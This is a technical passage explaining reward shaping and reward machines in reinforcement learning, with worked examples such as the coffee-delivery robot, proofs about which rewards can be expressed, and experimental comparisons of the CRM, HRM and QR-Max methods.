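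The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, though a designer who already knew these values would not need to train an agent. In the corridor example, the values were about 0.98, 0.99 and 1. With these as potentials, every step forward gives a total reward of 0 and every step back gives about −0.02, so the agent can learn the right direction from the next reward alone.

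In practice, designers estimate the potential. In one test task from Ng and colleagues' paper, an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. According to Klassen's summary, Ng and colleagues guessed the task's length t and set the potential to rise by t/5 with each flag. This requires a record of how many flags the agent has collected. A reward machine keeps a similar record, and Toro Icarte and colleagues use the machine to compute potentials automatically.

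A plausible potential can fail to speed up learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on a 9×9 grid with a line of lava across it and a single gap. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest walkable path. The agent learned clearly faster with the shortest-path potential than with the sparse reward alone. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference, presumably because it often pointed the agent toward the lava instead of the gap.

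The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials were zero in the states that end an episode, as the theorem requires, and negative everywhere else. Lava ends the episode, so stepping into it from halfway along the route earned about 0.5 immediately, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards add up to the same total either way, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent early in training responds mostly to the immediate reward.

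Even with the shortest-path potential, in some runs the agent got stuck in loops and never learned. This happened in an easier task, with a wall instead of lava, when the agent could see only 5×5 tiles.

### A penalty that stops exploration

A small change to the reward can stop learning altogether, even when the intended behaviour remains optimal. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen found this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026). They compared six neural networks, five with a memory of past observations and one without. They trained each network on its own and with two exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching something new within an episode. They ran each combination ten times.

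In their main task, MysteryPath, the agent has 128 steps to follow an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent can find it by trial and error if it remembers which steps were safe. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested four versions of the reward, each with 1 for reaching the goal:

- The sparse version adds nothing else.
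- The penalty version takes away 1/128 for each step off the path.
- The progress version adds 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.
- The distractor version adds 0.1/128 for going back to a tile the agent has already visited.

The table gives success rates for two of the networks, with and without a bonus called E3B. GRU is an older type of memory network, and GatedDeltaNet is a newer one.

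| Reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, with E3B | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet, with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Penalty | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Progress | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Distractor | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

With the penalty and no bonus, none of the six networks reached the goal even once in 20 million steps. An untrained agent loses a little reward each time it leaves the path and almost never reaches the goal, so it first learns to stay on tiles it knows are safe and then never learns that reaching the goal earns a reward.

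Malegaonkar and colleagues say the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. That is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path, since any other agent has to risk some falls to find it. But the total penalty is small. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet fell about seven times per episode, which reduced its reward by about 0.05, and it reached the goal in most episodes. Standing still earns no reward, so trying to reach the goal is still a much better policy.

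Success without a bonus also fell with the distractor reward, to between 0.01 and 0.07, even though an agent that only revisited tiles forever could collect at most about 0.16, far less than the goal is worth.

Both exploration bonuses got the agents moving again. One averaged only 0.3 times the penalty for a fall, so it can't have worked by outweighing that penalty. But neither bonus is potential-based, so using either one loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

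For a bonus to help, the agent must also be able to remember what it finds. On MysteryPath with the sparse reward, E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate by 0.46 and GRU's by 0.04, while the success rate of the network without memory fell from 0.06 to zero. In a second task, the agent had to remember only one object, seen near the start, and later choose its match. There, E3B raised GRU's success rate from 0.50, the rate for guessing, to 0.92. A third task presented a list of symbols to memorise, so there was nothing to explore, and neither bonus made much difference. All three tasks had discrete actions and all the agents used the same learning algorithm, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

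With the progress reward and no exploration bonus, GatedDeltaNet reached a success rate of 0.67, and adding E3B made four of the five memory networks worse. But to give a progress reward, the designer's code needs access to the hidden path and has to track the agent's progress along it.

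## What is a reward machine, and what can it express?

Like the progress reward on MysteryPath, most rewards for tasks with several stages need a record of what the agent has already done. A programmer can keep this record in a few variables in the reward code, but then neither the agent nor a person checking the reward can easily see what the stages are. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed keeping the record in a separate object called a reward machine.

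A reward machine is a finite-state machine, which means it has a fixed list of states, is in exactly one of them at any time, and follows rules for moving between them. A turnstile works this way. It is either locked or unlocked, a coin unlocks it, and the next push through locks it again.

### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine takes events as input, rather than the raw state of the environment. Events are true-or-false statements such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". After each step, a piece of code called the labelling function takes the old environment state s, the action a and the new state s′, and returns the set of events that are true for that step. This set is often empty.

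In the revised definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine itself has five parts:

- U is a finite set of machine states, which stand for the stages of the task.
- u₀ is the machine state at the start of every episode.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. It can be empty if the task never ends.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of events, and returns the next machine state.
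- δᵣ is the reward output.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes the current machine state and the events, and returns a number. In the general form, each machine state outputs a reward function, which computes the reward for the step from s, a and s′. For example, a delivery robot could lose reward in proportion to the battery power it uses, but only while it is carrying a parcel. The examples below all use the simple form.

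Designers usually draw the machine as a diagram, with an arrow for each transition. Each arrow is labeled with a reward and a guard, the logical condition that must hold for the machine to follow that arrow. For any set of events, exactly one of the arrows leaving a state must apply, or the next machine state would be undefined.

### Fetching coffee

The standard example is a robot on a grid that represents an office. The robot picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee tile and delivers it by stepping on the office tile. Some tiles hold decorations, which the robot breaks if it steps on them. Its task is to deliver a coffee without breaking anything.

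The machine needs only two states besides the terminal one. In u₀ the robot has no coffee yet, and in u₁ it has one.

| Machine state | Guard | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Coffee, and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | Office, and no decoration | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |

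The next table shows two runs. In the first, the robot visits the office without coffee, then fetches a coffee and delivers it. In the second, it fetches a coffee but walks into a decoration on the way back.

| Run | Event | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Office | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| Success | None | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| Success | Coffee | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
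| Success | None | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| Success | Office | u₁ | End | 1 |
| Failure | Coffee | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| Failure | None | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| Failure | Decoration | u₁ | End | 0 |

In the successful run, the robot enters the office tile twice and earns a reward only the second time. Without the machine, a reward of 1 for entering the office would teach the robot to skip the coffee.

The failed run earns 0, the same as a run in which the robot never moves. The robot learns to avoid decorations only because it can no longer earn 1 after breaking one. If something blocked every coffee tile, the robot would have no reason to prefer standing still to smashing a vase. A designer who cares about the vase could change the reward on both decoration arrows to −1, although a penalty can also discourage an untrained agent from exploring, as it did on MysteryPath.

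Other tasks in the same office need machines with different structures. If the robot has to patrol four points in order, the machine has four states in a loop, with a reward of 1 on the arrow that closes the loop and no terminal state. If the robot has to deliver both coffee and mail, and may collect them in either order, the machine needs a state for each combination of things collected so far: neither, coffee only, mail only, and both.

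### Pairing the environment with the machine

Suppose the coffee is at the west end of a corridor and the office is at the east end. In the middle of the corridor, the robot should go east if it has coffee and west if it doesn't. A Q-learning agent that sees only its position has one table entry for each direction from that tile, whether or not it has coffee, so it can't learn when to go each way. Entering the office also earns 1 on some visits and 0 on others, for no reason the agent can see. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) describe this problem in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. An earlier system, RMLGym, calculated rewards from a record of past events but did not show that record to the agent, so the rewards could look random.

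The solution is to let the agent see the machine state too. The agent then treats the pair (s, u) as the state, where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. When it takes action a, it moves to a new pair (s′, u′) with probability

p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

where L is the labelling function. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In words, the environment moves as it always did, and the machine then follows its rules. Neither the probability nor the reward depends on anything earlier than the current pair, so the reward is Markovian over pairs even though it isn't Markovian over positions. Mathematicians call the set of all pairs a product, and the method takes its name, the product construction, from this.

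The result is an ordinary MDP, so any MDP algorithm can run on it. Q-learning needs only a larger table, with an entry Q(s, u, a) for each environment state, machine state and action. In an office with 100 tiles and four actions, the coffee reward machine doubles the table from 400 entries to 800. The robot can now learn to go west from (corridor, u₀) and east from (corridor, u₁). The guarantee that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy still holds.

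Before reward machines, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) had already paired environment states with the states of finite automata, using one automaton for each logical formula that earned a reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the agent use the reward machine's rules, not just its current state, to learn faster.

For the coffee task, a designer could add a "carrying coffee" variable to the environment state instead of using a machine. A machine is useful because it lists exactly which information the reward depends on. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. The machine for this task needs only two states. A request moves it from "nothing owed" to "coffee owed", and a delivery moves it back and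 earns the reward.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

For some tasks, no Markovian reward is right, so adjusting the reward values will never work. This differs from the two kinds of misspecification discussed so far, in which a good reward exists but the designer has failed to write it.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there is an environment with a task that no Markovian reward can express. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one.

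One counterexample works for all three definitions. An agent walks through two rooms (the states) and presses either a red or a blue button (the actions) in each. It should press one button of each colour, in either order. The agent sees only which room it is in.

Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for pressing red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in the second. The four possible runs have these returns:

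| Buttons pressed | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | r₁ + γ b₂ |
| Blue, then red | Yes | b₁ + γ r₂ |
| Red, then red | No | r₁ + γ r₂ |
| Blue, then blue | No | b₁ + γ b₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to r₁ + b₁ + γ(r₂ + b₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable runs can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards and γ are. If the designer makes both acceptable runs optimal, the other two become optimal as well. Suppose the designer gives 1 for red in the first room, 1 for blue in the second, and 0 otherwise. Red then blue earns 1 + γ, the most of any run. Blue then red is also acceptable but earns 0, less than the unacceptable run of two reds, which earns 1.

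A reward machine with three non-terminal states solves the problem. It moves to one state if the first button pressed is red and to another if it is blue. From either state, it gives a reward of 1 if the second button is the other colour. Both acceptable runs now earn γ and both unacceptable runs earn 0.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains what goes wrong without the machine by listing the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for some Markovian reward to match it. Four are the standard conditions for rational choice in decision theory. The fifth implies that the agent's preference between two futures can't depend on the step that came before. The two-button task breaks this condition, since pressing blue next is better after red and worse after blue. The paper adds that enlarging the state can resolve the counterexample, as the product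 construction does.

More natural tasks have the same difficulty. Abel and colleagues mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In a blog post about the work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going. A machine can record the direction, provided that the labelling function can read the agent's actions. (In the 2018 definition it read only the new state, which in a grid world may be just a position. The revised definition removed this restriction.)

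Abel and colleagues give a second type of counterexample, which a reward machine can't fix. In it, the designer requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches under the policies in question. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical trajectories, so no reward based on trajectories can separate them. Bowling and colleagues don't regard this as a real failure of reward, because the outcomes are the same.

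Abel and colleagues measured how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching Markovian reward. They drew 200 random sets for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can't infer from this how often a designer would run into a task that needs memory, because random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want from robots. A designer can also often avoid the problem by asking for less variety. If only clockwise laps are acceptable, a reward of 1 for each clockwise step is enough.

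The designer can find out in advance whether a suitable Markovian reward exists. As in the proof by Skalse and colleagues, a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its visit counts, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. The method requires the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer of a real robot rarely has. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

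### The limits of a finite memory

A reward machine has a finite number of states, and its only memory is its current state. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, it can express a reward that depends on the past if that reward depends only on which of a finite list of regular expressions the history matches. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. The successful coffee run matches one: any number of steps without getting coffee or breaking a decoration, then getting coffee, then any number of steps without reaching the office or breaking a decoration, then reaching the office.

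Reward machines can express many kinds of task, including sequences, loops, choices and rules about what must never happen. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* that designers can also write tasks in other formal languages and translate them into reward machines. These languages include versions of temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "eventually A" and "never B".

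A reward machine can't count without an upper bound, because it has a fixed, finite number of states. Suppose a robot collects some letters and then has to make exactly as many coffees. If the machine has five states, at least two of the six letter counts from 0 to 5 must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are two and four. From then on, the machine gives the same rewards for the same events in both runs, so making two coffees and stopping earns the same reward in each, although it is correct only when the robot collected two letters. A machine with more states can count higher, but it fails in the same way once the number of letters is large enough.

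If the count has an upper bound, a large enough machine can handle it. Every task with a time limit has such a bound, because a robot can't collect more than 100 letters in 100 steps. But the machine needs more states as the bound grows. Suppose the robot in the original example has to deliver three coffees, one at a time. The machine must record how many coffees the robot has delivered (0, 1 or 2) and whether it is carrying one, so it needs 3 × 2 = 6 states instead of 2. For n coffees, it needs 2n states.

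Adding a second count multiplies the number of states. Suppose the robot must also deliver three letters, one at a time, and can mix the two jobs in any order. Each job has seven possible stages, including "finished", so the machine needs 7 × 7 − 1 = 48 non-terminal states. With ten coffees and ten letters, it needs 21 × 21 − 1 = 440. In the office with 100 tiles and four actions, the Q-table grows from 800 entries to 176,000.

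Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) encountered this growth in *Counting Reward Automata*. In their version of the office, the robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and delivers everything. A machine with two counters needed only three non-terminal states. Ordinary reward machines for the same task grew with the maximum amount of mail, and Bester and colleagues had to write complex algorithms to generate them. They note that such machines are also hard to check for mistakes, which weakens one of the main reasons for writing a reward as a machine. Varricchione and colleagues point out that the agent still has to learn what to do at each value of each counter, so counters don't eliminate the growth.

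Storing an order takes even more states than storing a number. Varricchione and colleagues describe a robot that must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route, as a rescue robot might if it knew only one safe path. With four directions at each step, there are 4¹⁰ sequences of ten moves, or about a million. Walls rule out many of them, but a machine whose only memory is its current state may need a separate state for each remaining route.

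Reward machines are also limited by their events, each of which is only true or false. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Numeric Reward Machines* that an ordinary reward machine can read "the robot has reached the gold" but not the distance to the gold. A designer can add an event such as "the distance has decreased", but the machine still can't read the distance itself.

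## Does an agent learn faster when it can see the reward machine?

In the product construction, the agent sees the machine's current state but not its rules, so it has to learn each stage of a task from scratch. A robot that has learned to navigate the office before picking up coffee must learn to navigate it again while carrying coffee, because Q(s, u₀, a) and Q(s, u₁, a) are separate table entries.

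Toro Icarte and colleagues propose three ways for the agent to use the reward machine's rules. The baseline for all three is ordinary learning on pairs of environment state and machine state.

### Learning from what would have happened

The first method is counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, the agent works out what the machine would have done in each of its states and learns from all the results.

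Suppose the robot is next to the office, has no coffee yet, and steps east onto the office tile. The baseline agent learns one thing from this, which is that the step earned nothing. With CRM, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It records the real transition, from tile s to tile s′ by the action "east".
2. It runs the labelling function, which returns the event "office".
3. For each machine state, it looks up the reward and the next machine state for that event.
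4. It makes one Q-learning update for each machine state.

For the coffee machine, this gives two updates:

| Machine state assumed | Reward | Next machine state | Did it really happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | 0 | u₀ | Yes |
| u₁ (has coffee) | 1 | End | No |

If the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, the second update raises Q(s, u₁, east) to 0.5. The robot now has a first estimate of the value of moving east from s with a coffee, even though it has never held one. As it continues to wander, the value spreads back from the office tile by tile, as in the corridor example. By the time it finds the coffee machine, the table may already contain a route to the office.

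Suppose an untrained robot finds the coffee in one episode out of ten and, independently, reaches the office afterwards in one out of ten. The baseline agent gets its first reward after about 100 episodes. If the robot is as likely to reach the office without coffee as with it, an agent using CRM gets its first counterfactual reward after about ten.

The invented experience is as good as real experience because carrying a coffee doesn't change how the robot moves. The probability p(s′ | s, a) is the same in every machine state, and the machine's rules give the exact reward and next machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore prove that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. The learning method must be off-policy, because the robot chose its action for the machine state it was in, not for the others.

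The original 2018 method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea as CRM but keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. When Q-values are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM needs a single network that takes the machine state as an input. CRM is much easier to program because the agent only has to add the extra experiences to its training memory. In one comparison the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a network with three layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's networks had six layers of 64 units.

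The same approach works for other things that the reward depends on but the environment doesn't. *About Time* (2025) applies it to reward machines with clocks, which can require an agent to finish a stage within a time limit. The agent learns from hypothetical clock readings and delays instead of hypothetical machine states. In two small grid worlds, this raised returns significantly and shortened the episodes.

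### One sub-policy for each transition

The second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), splits the task into smaller ones. Each arrow in the machine gets its own sub-policy, and a high-level policy decides which arrow to aim for next.

The machine for delivering both coffee and mail has five arrows that lead to a new state: coffee first, mail first, mail after coffee, coffee after mail, and delivery. The experiments did not use the four arrows that stay in the same state, because no good plan needs them. At the start, the high-level policy chooses between "coffee first" and "mail first". The sub-policy it picks controls the robot until the machine changes state, and then the high-level policy chooses again. The high-level policy can learn to fetch the closer item first.

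A sub-policy learns from the machine's reward plus a bonus for causing the intended transition, which was 1 in the tabular experiments. All the sub-policies learn from every step, whichever one is in control, so the robot can get better at fetching mail while it is looking for coffee. The bonuses also give the robot rewards to learn from long before it first completes the task.

The weakness of HRM is that it trains each sub-policy without regard to what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The best route uses the second machine and takes 9 steps. But the sub-policy for getting coffee receives its bonus as soon as the robot has coffee, so it learns to go to the first machine, and the whole task takes 15 steps. The high-level policy can't correct this, because it can only choose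 the sub-policy for getting coffee, not which machine to use. More training doesn't help, since each sub-policy is already optimal for the reward it was given.

### Shaping computed from the machine

The third method automates potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potential the designer picks. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine, so the designer doesn't have to guess one. They treat the machine as a tiny environment in which the agent can trigger any event, and use value iteration to find the best return from each machine state. Value iteration repeatedly replaces each state's value with the highest available sum of reward and discounted next-state value, until the values stop changing.

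For the coffee task with gamma at 0.9, the best event in u₁ is reaching the office, which earns 1 and ends the task, so u₁ has a value of 1. The best event in u₀ is getting coffee, which earns nothing but leads to u₁, so u₀ has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The potential is the negative of the value: −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for the end. The extra reward for each step is then γΦ(u′) − Φ(u):

| What the robot does | Transition | Original reward | Extra reward |
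|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, without coffee | u₀ to u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Gets coffee | u₀ to u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| Breaks a decoration, without coffee | u₀ to End | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Nothing relevant, with coffee | u₁ to u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| Breaks a decoration, with coffee | u₁ to End | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Delivers the coffee | u₁ to End | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

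Shaping doesn't change how the runs rank, even though the robot now earns 0.09 for each step it stands around and 0.9 for breaking a decoration. Every run starts in u₀, so shaping adds exactly 0.9 to every return. A robot that waits forever collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. One that breaks a decoration on its first step also gets 0.9, and so does one that waits for a while and then breaks it. All three returns were 0 before shaping. If the robot gets coffee on step 5 and delivers it on step 10, its return rises from 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to about 1.29.

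Giving broken decorations a worse potential than a successful delivery would break the guarantee, as in Grześ's example.

It is less clear why this potential should speed up learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that the rise from 0.09 to 0.1 gives the robot a reason to fetch the coffee. However, the step that fetches it earns no extra reward, and with discounting, that missing reward exactly cancels the later gain. The starting values of the Q-table may be a better explanation. In the experiments with tables, every entry started at 2, which encourages exploration by making untried actions look attractive. Wiewiora showed that shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to those starting values, which here lowers them to 1.1 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. No policy in the coffee task can earn more than 1 without shaping, so the lower values are still optimistic, but the agent has much less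 overestimation to correct.

The method works only for simple reward machines, because value iteration on the machine needs a fixed number on each arrow.

### Experiments in four environments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in two grid worlds and two continuous environments. They measured average reward per step because discounting can exaggerate small differences. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second earns 96% of the best policy's average reward per step, but only 66% of its discounted reward at a gamma of 0.9.

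In the office world, the agent had four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four points, all without breaking a decoration. It switched tasks after every episode. This suits CRM and HRM, because a step taken for one task also produces updates for the other three. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly reached the best policy on all four tasks and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. In another 60 runs with only the coffee-and-mail task, CRM still outperformed the baseline, but by a smaller margin.

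The second grid world resembles the game Minecraft. The agent gathers raw materials and makes things with them. To make a bridge, for example, it must get iron and wood in either order and then visit a factory. The experiment used ten tasks and ten random maps, with six trials on each map. The methods ranked in a similar order, but the gap to the baseline was much larger. The paper describes Q-learning alone as "hopeless" in this world because rewards are so rare.

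In both grid worlds, shaping helped the baseline and CRM but not HRM. It made HRM worse in the office world, and Toro Icarte and colleagues couldn't establish why.

The water world is a box of coloured balls that bounce off the walls. The agent steers a white ball and has to touch the others in a given order, and in some tasks it fails if it touches a wrong colour. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agents used a version of DQN instead of a table. On ten random maps with two trials each, CRM performed best, and HRM again learned quickly but reached worse policies. Shaping lowered the performance of every method when the agent learned all ten tasks together. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the result fits the broader finding that shaping did not help in continuous environments.

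The last environment, HalfCheetah, is a simulated running robot with six joints. The agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint, so it has infinitely many possible actions. In the first of two tasks, it had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. Over 20 runs, agents with CRM averaged about nine laps by the end of training, and agents with HRM about six. The HRM agents ran at full speed until they reached each point and then overshot it, whereas the CRM agents learned to slow down first. The baseline did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

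Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to suit HRM and to be difficult for CRM. The robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and it received a reward of 1,000 only at the end. HRM agents reached the last marker in fewer than 90 steps. CRM agents reached it in about 120 steps in some runs but were unreliable.

CRM helps little here because the robot has no useful experience to share across stages. In the back-and-forth task, a robot that happens to reach one point while trying to reach the other learns something about both stages. In the second task, the only arrow with a large reward requires the robot to be at the last marker, and it can't get there without passing the others. Until it does, every counterfactual update contains only the penalty for force. HRM avoids this problem because its sub-policies earn a bonus at every marker.

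### The cost in computing time

All these comparisons count steps in the environment. CRM makes one update per machine state at each step and HRM makes one per arrow, so both need more computing per step. When an agent learns several tasks, it makes these updates for all of their machines. The average running times were:

| Environment | Setting | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (seconds) | One task | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
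| Office (seconds) | Four tasks | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| Minecraft-like grid (minutes) | One task | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Minecraft-like grid (minutes) | Ten tasks | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world (hours) | One task | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Water world (hours) | Ten tasks | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | Back and forth | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | Five markers | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

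CRM is slowest relative to the baseline on the Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, where it takes about 38 times as long. In a fast simulator, a designer could use that time to run more baseline episodes, although the baseline's results on HalfCheetah suggest that this isn't always enough. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and wears out parts, so extra computing is usually worthwhile if it reduces the number of steps. The updates can also run in parallel, which is probably why CRM takes little extra time in the neural-network experiments with a single task.

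### How much can the structure save?

Theoretical work gives some idea of how the savings grow with the size of the machine. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) starts from R-Max, an older algorithm in which the agent builds a model of the environment. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold m, the agent assumes the action leads to the highest possible reward, which pushes it to try the action again. After that, it plans with the outcome frequencies it has observed.

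Let S, A and U be the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states. If R-Max runs on pairs, it may need up to S × U × A × m observations, because it learns the effect of each action separately for every machine state. A new version, QR-Max, learns the environment once and the machine once. For a machine whose transitions are not random, this takes at most

S × A × m + S × U

observations. In an office with 100 tiles and four actions, the machine for ten coffees and ten letters had 440 states. With m at 39, the value used in the experiments, R-Max on pairs needs up to about 6.9 million observations and QR-Max needs up to 59,600. For the two-state coffee machine, the figures are 31,200 and 15,800, so the saving is only about half.

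Trapasso and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, QR-Max acts noticeably worse than the best policy on at most a polynomial number of steps. CRM has a much weaker guarantee, which is only that the agent converges to the best policy in the limit.

The experiments used grids based on the office world, with actions that sometimes had unintended effects. The table gives the number of steps, averaged over ten runs, until a statistical test could no longer distinguish the agent's policy from the best one. QR-MaxRM is a version of QR-Max that is given the machine's rules and also learns from counterfactual experience.

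| Task | QRM | R-Max on pairs | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a letter and a coffee (10×10) | 162,040 | 49,759 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| Office with walls and decorations (12×9) | 225,140 | 272,080 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| Maze with two coffee machines (15×15) | 9,910,340 | 82,000 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

The last two columns give the closest evidence on this question. Both agents see the machine's current state, but only the second has access to its rules, and that agent needs 3.5 to 8 times fewer steps.

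The maze exposes a weakness of counterfactual experience. Delivering coffee from one machine earns 1, and delivering it from the other, which is farther away, earns 1,000. The QRM agent knew the rules but spent nearly 10 million steps getting past the nearer machine. Counterfactual updates draw more lessons from the places an agent visits, but they don't send it anywhere new. QR-Max explores deliberately, because anything it hasn't tried enough looks valuable. (A different exploration rate or different starting values might have helped QRM, which is sensitive to such settings.)

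Other researchers have studied regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, allow the machine's own transitions to be random, as when a robot arrives to collect an item that isn't ready yet. If the agent knows the machine, their algorithm's regret over T steps, in episodes of H steps, grows roughly as

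√(H × S × A × T)

The number of machine states, U, appears in the bound only inside a logarithm. A standard algorithm that runs on pairs of environment and machine states can do no better in the worst case than √(H × U × S × A × T), which is larger by a factor of √U, or about 21 for the machine with 440 states.

This advantage holds for very long training. Lin and Zhang's simple formula applies once T is at least H³ × S³ × A², which is 16 trillion steps for the office with 100-step episodes. Before that, another term in the bound can dominate. Their bound is therefore better evidence of how regret scales than of how many training steps a designer would save in practice, though their algorithm also outperformed earlier methods in experiments.

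An agent can benefit from a reward machine's structure even if it doesn't know the machine's rules in advance. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that sees the machine's state but has to learn its transitions from experience. It proves smaller regret bounds for this agent than those of comparable algorithms that treat each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state.

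### Larger grids and a robot hand

Most of the methods above rely on tables or off-policy learning, but many engineers now use PPO, which is on-policy and can't directly use counterfactual experience. They can still show the agent the machine's state. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) did this in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* for a MiniGrid task where the agent must pick up a key and open a door. They wrote a three-state machine by hand and trained agents for 500,000 steps on seven grid sizes, with five runs per size.

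| Grid | Average reward, plain PPO | Average reward, PPO with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 7×7 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 8×8 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 9×9 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 10×10 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 11×11 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 12×12 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The averages and their spread imply that plain PPO failed completely in 14 of its 35 runs, while PPO with the machine never did. The overall difference is too large to be luck, although plain PPO's poor result on the smallest grid shows how noisy five runs can be. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the machine's state from the effect of the rewards the designers put on its arrows.

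Seeing the machine did not prevent a different problem in the same paper, in which some agents stopped partway through a task. A cart had to balance a pole while moving first to a region on its left and then to one on its right, and stay there. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at the start, 2 per step after the cart had reached the left region, and 10 per step in the right one. Some agents stayed on the left and earned about 800 in total, while completing the task would have earned about 3,000. The best policy under this reward was the intended one, but an agent already earning 2 per step had to risk dropping the pole to find it. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for too long, and all ten training runs then reached about 3,000.

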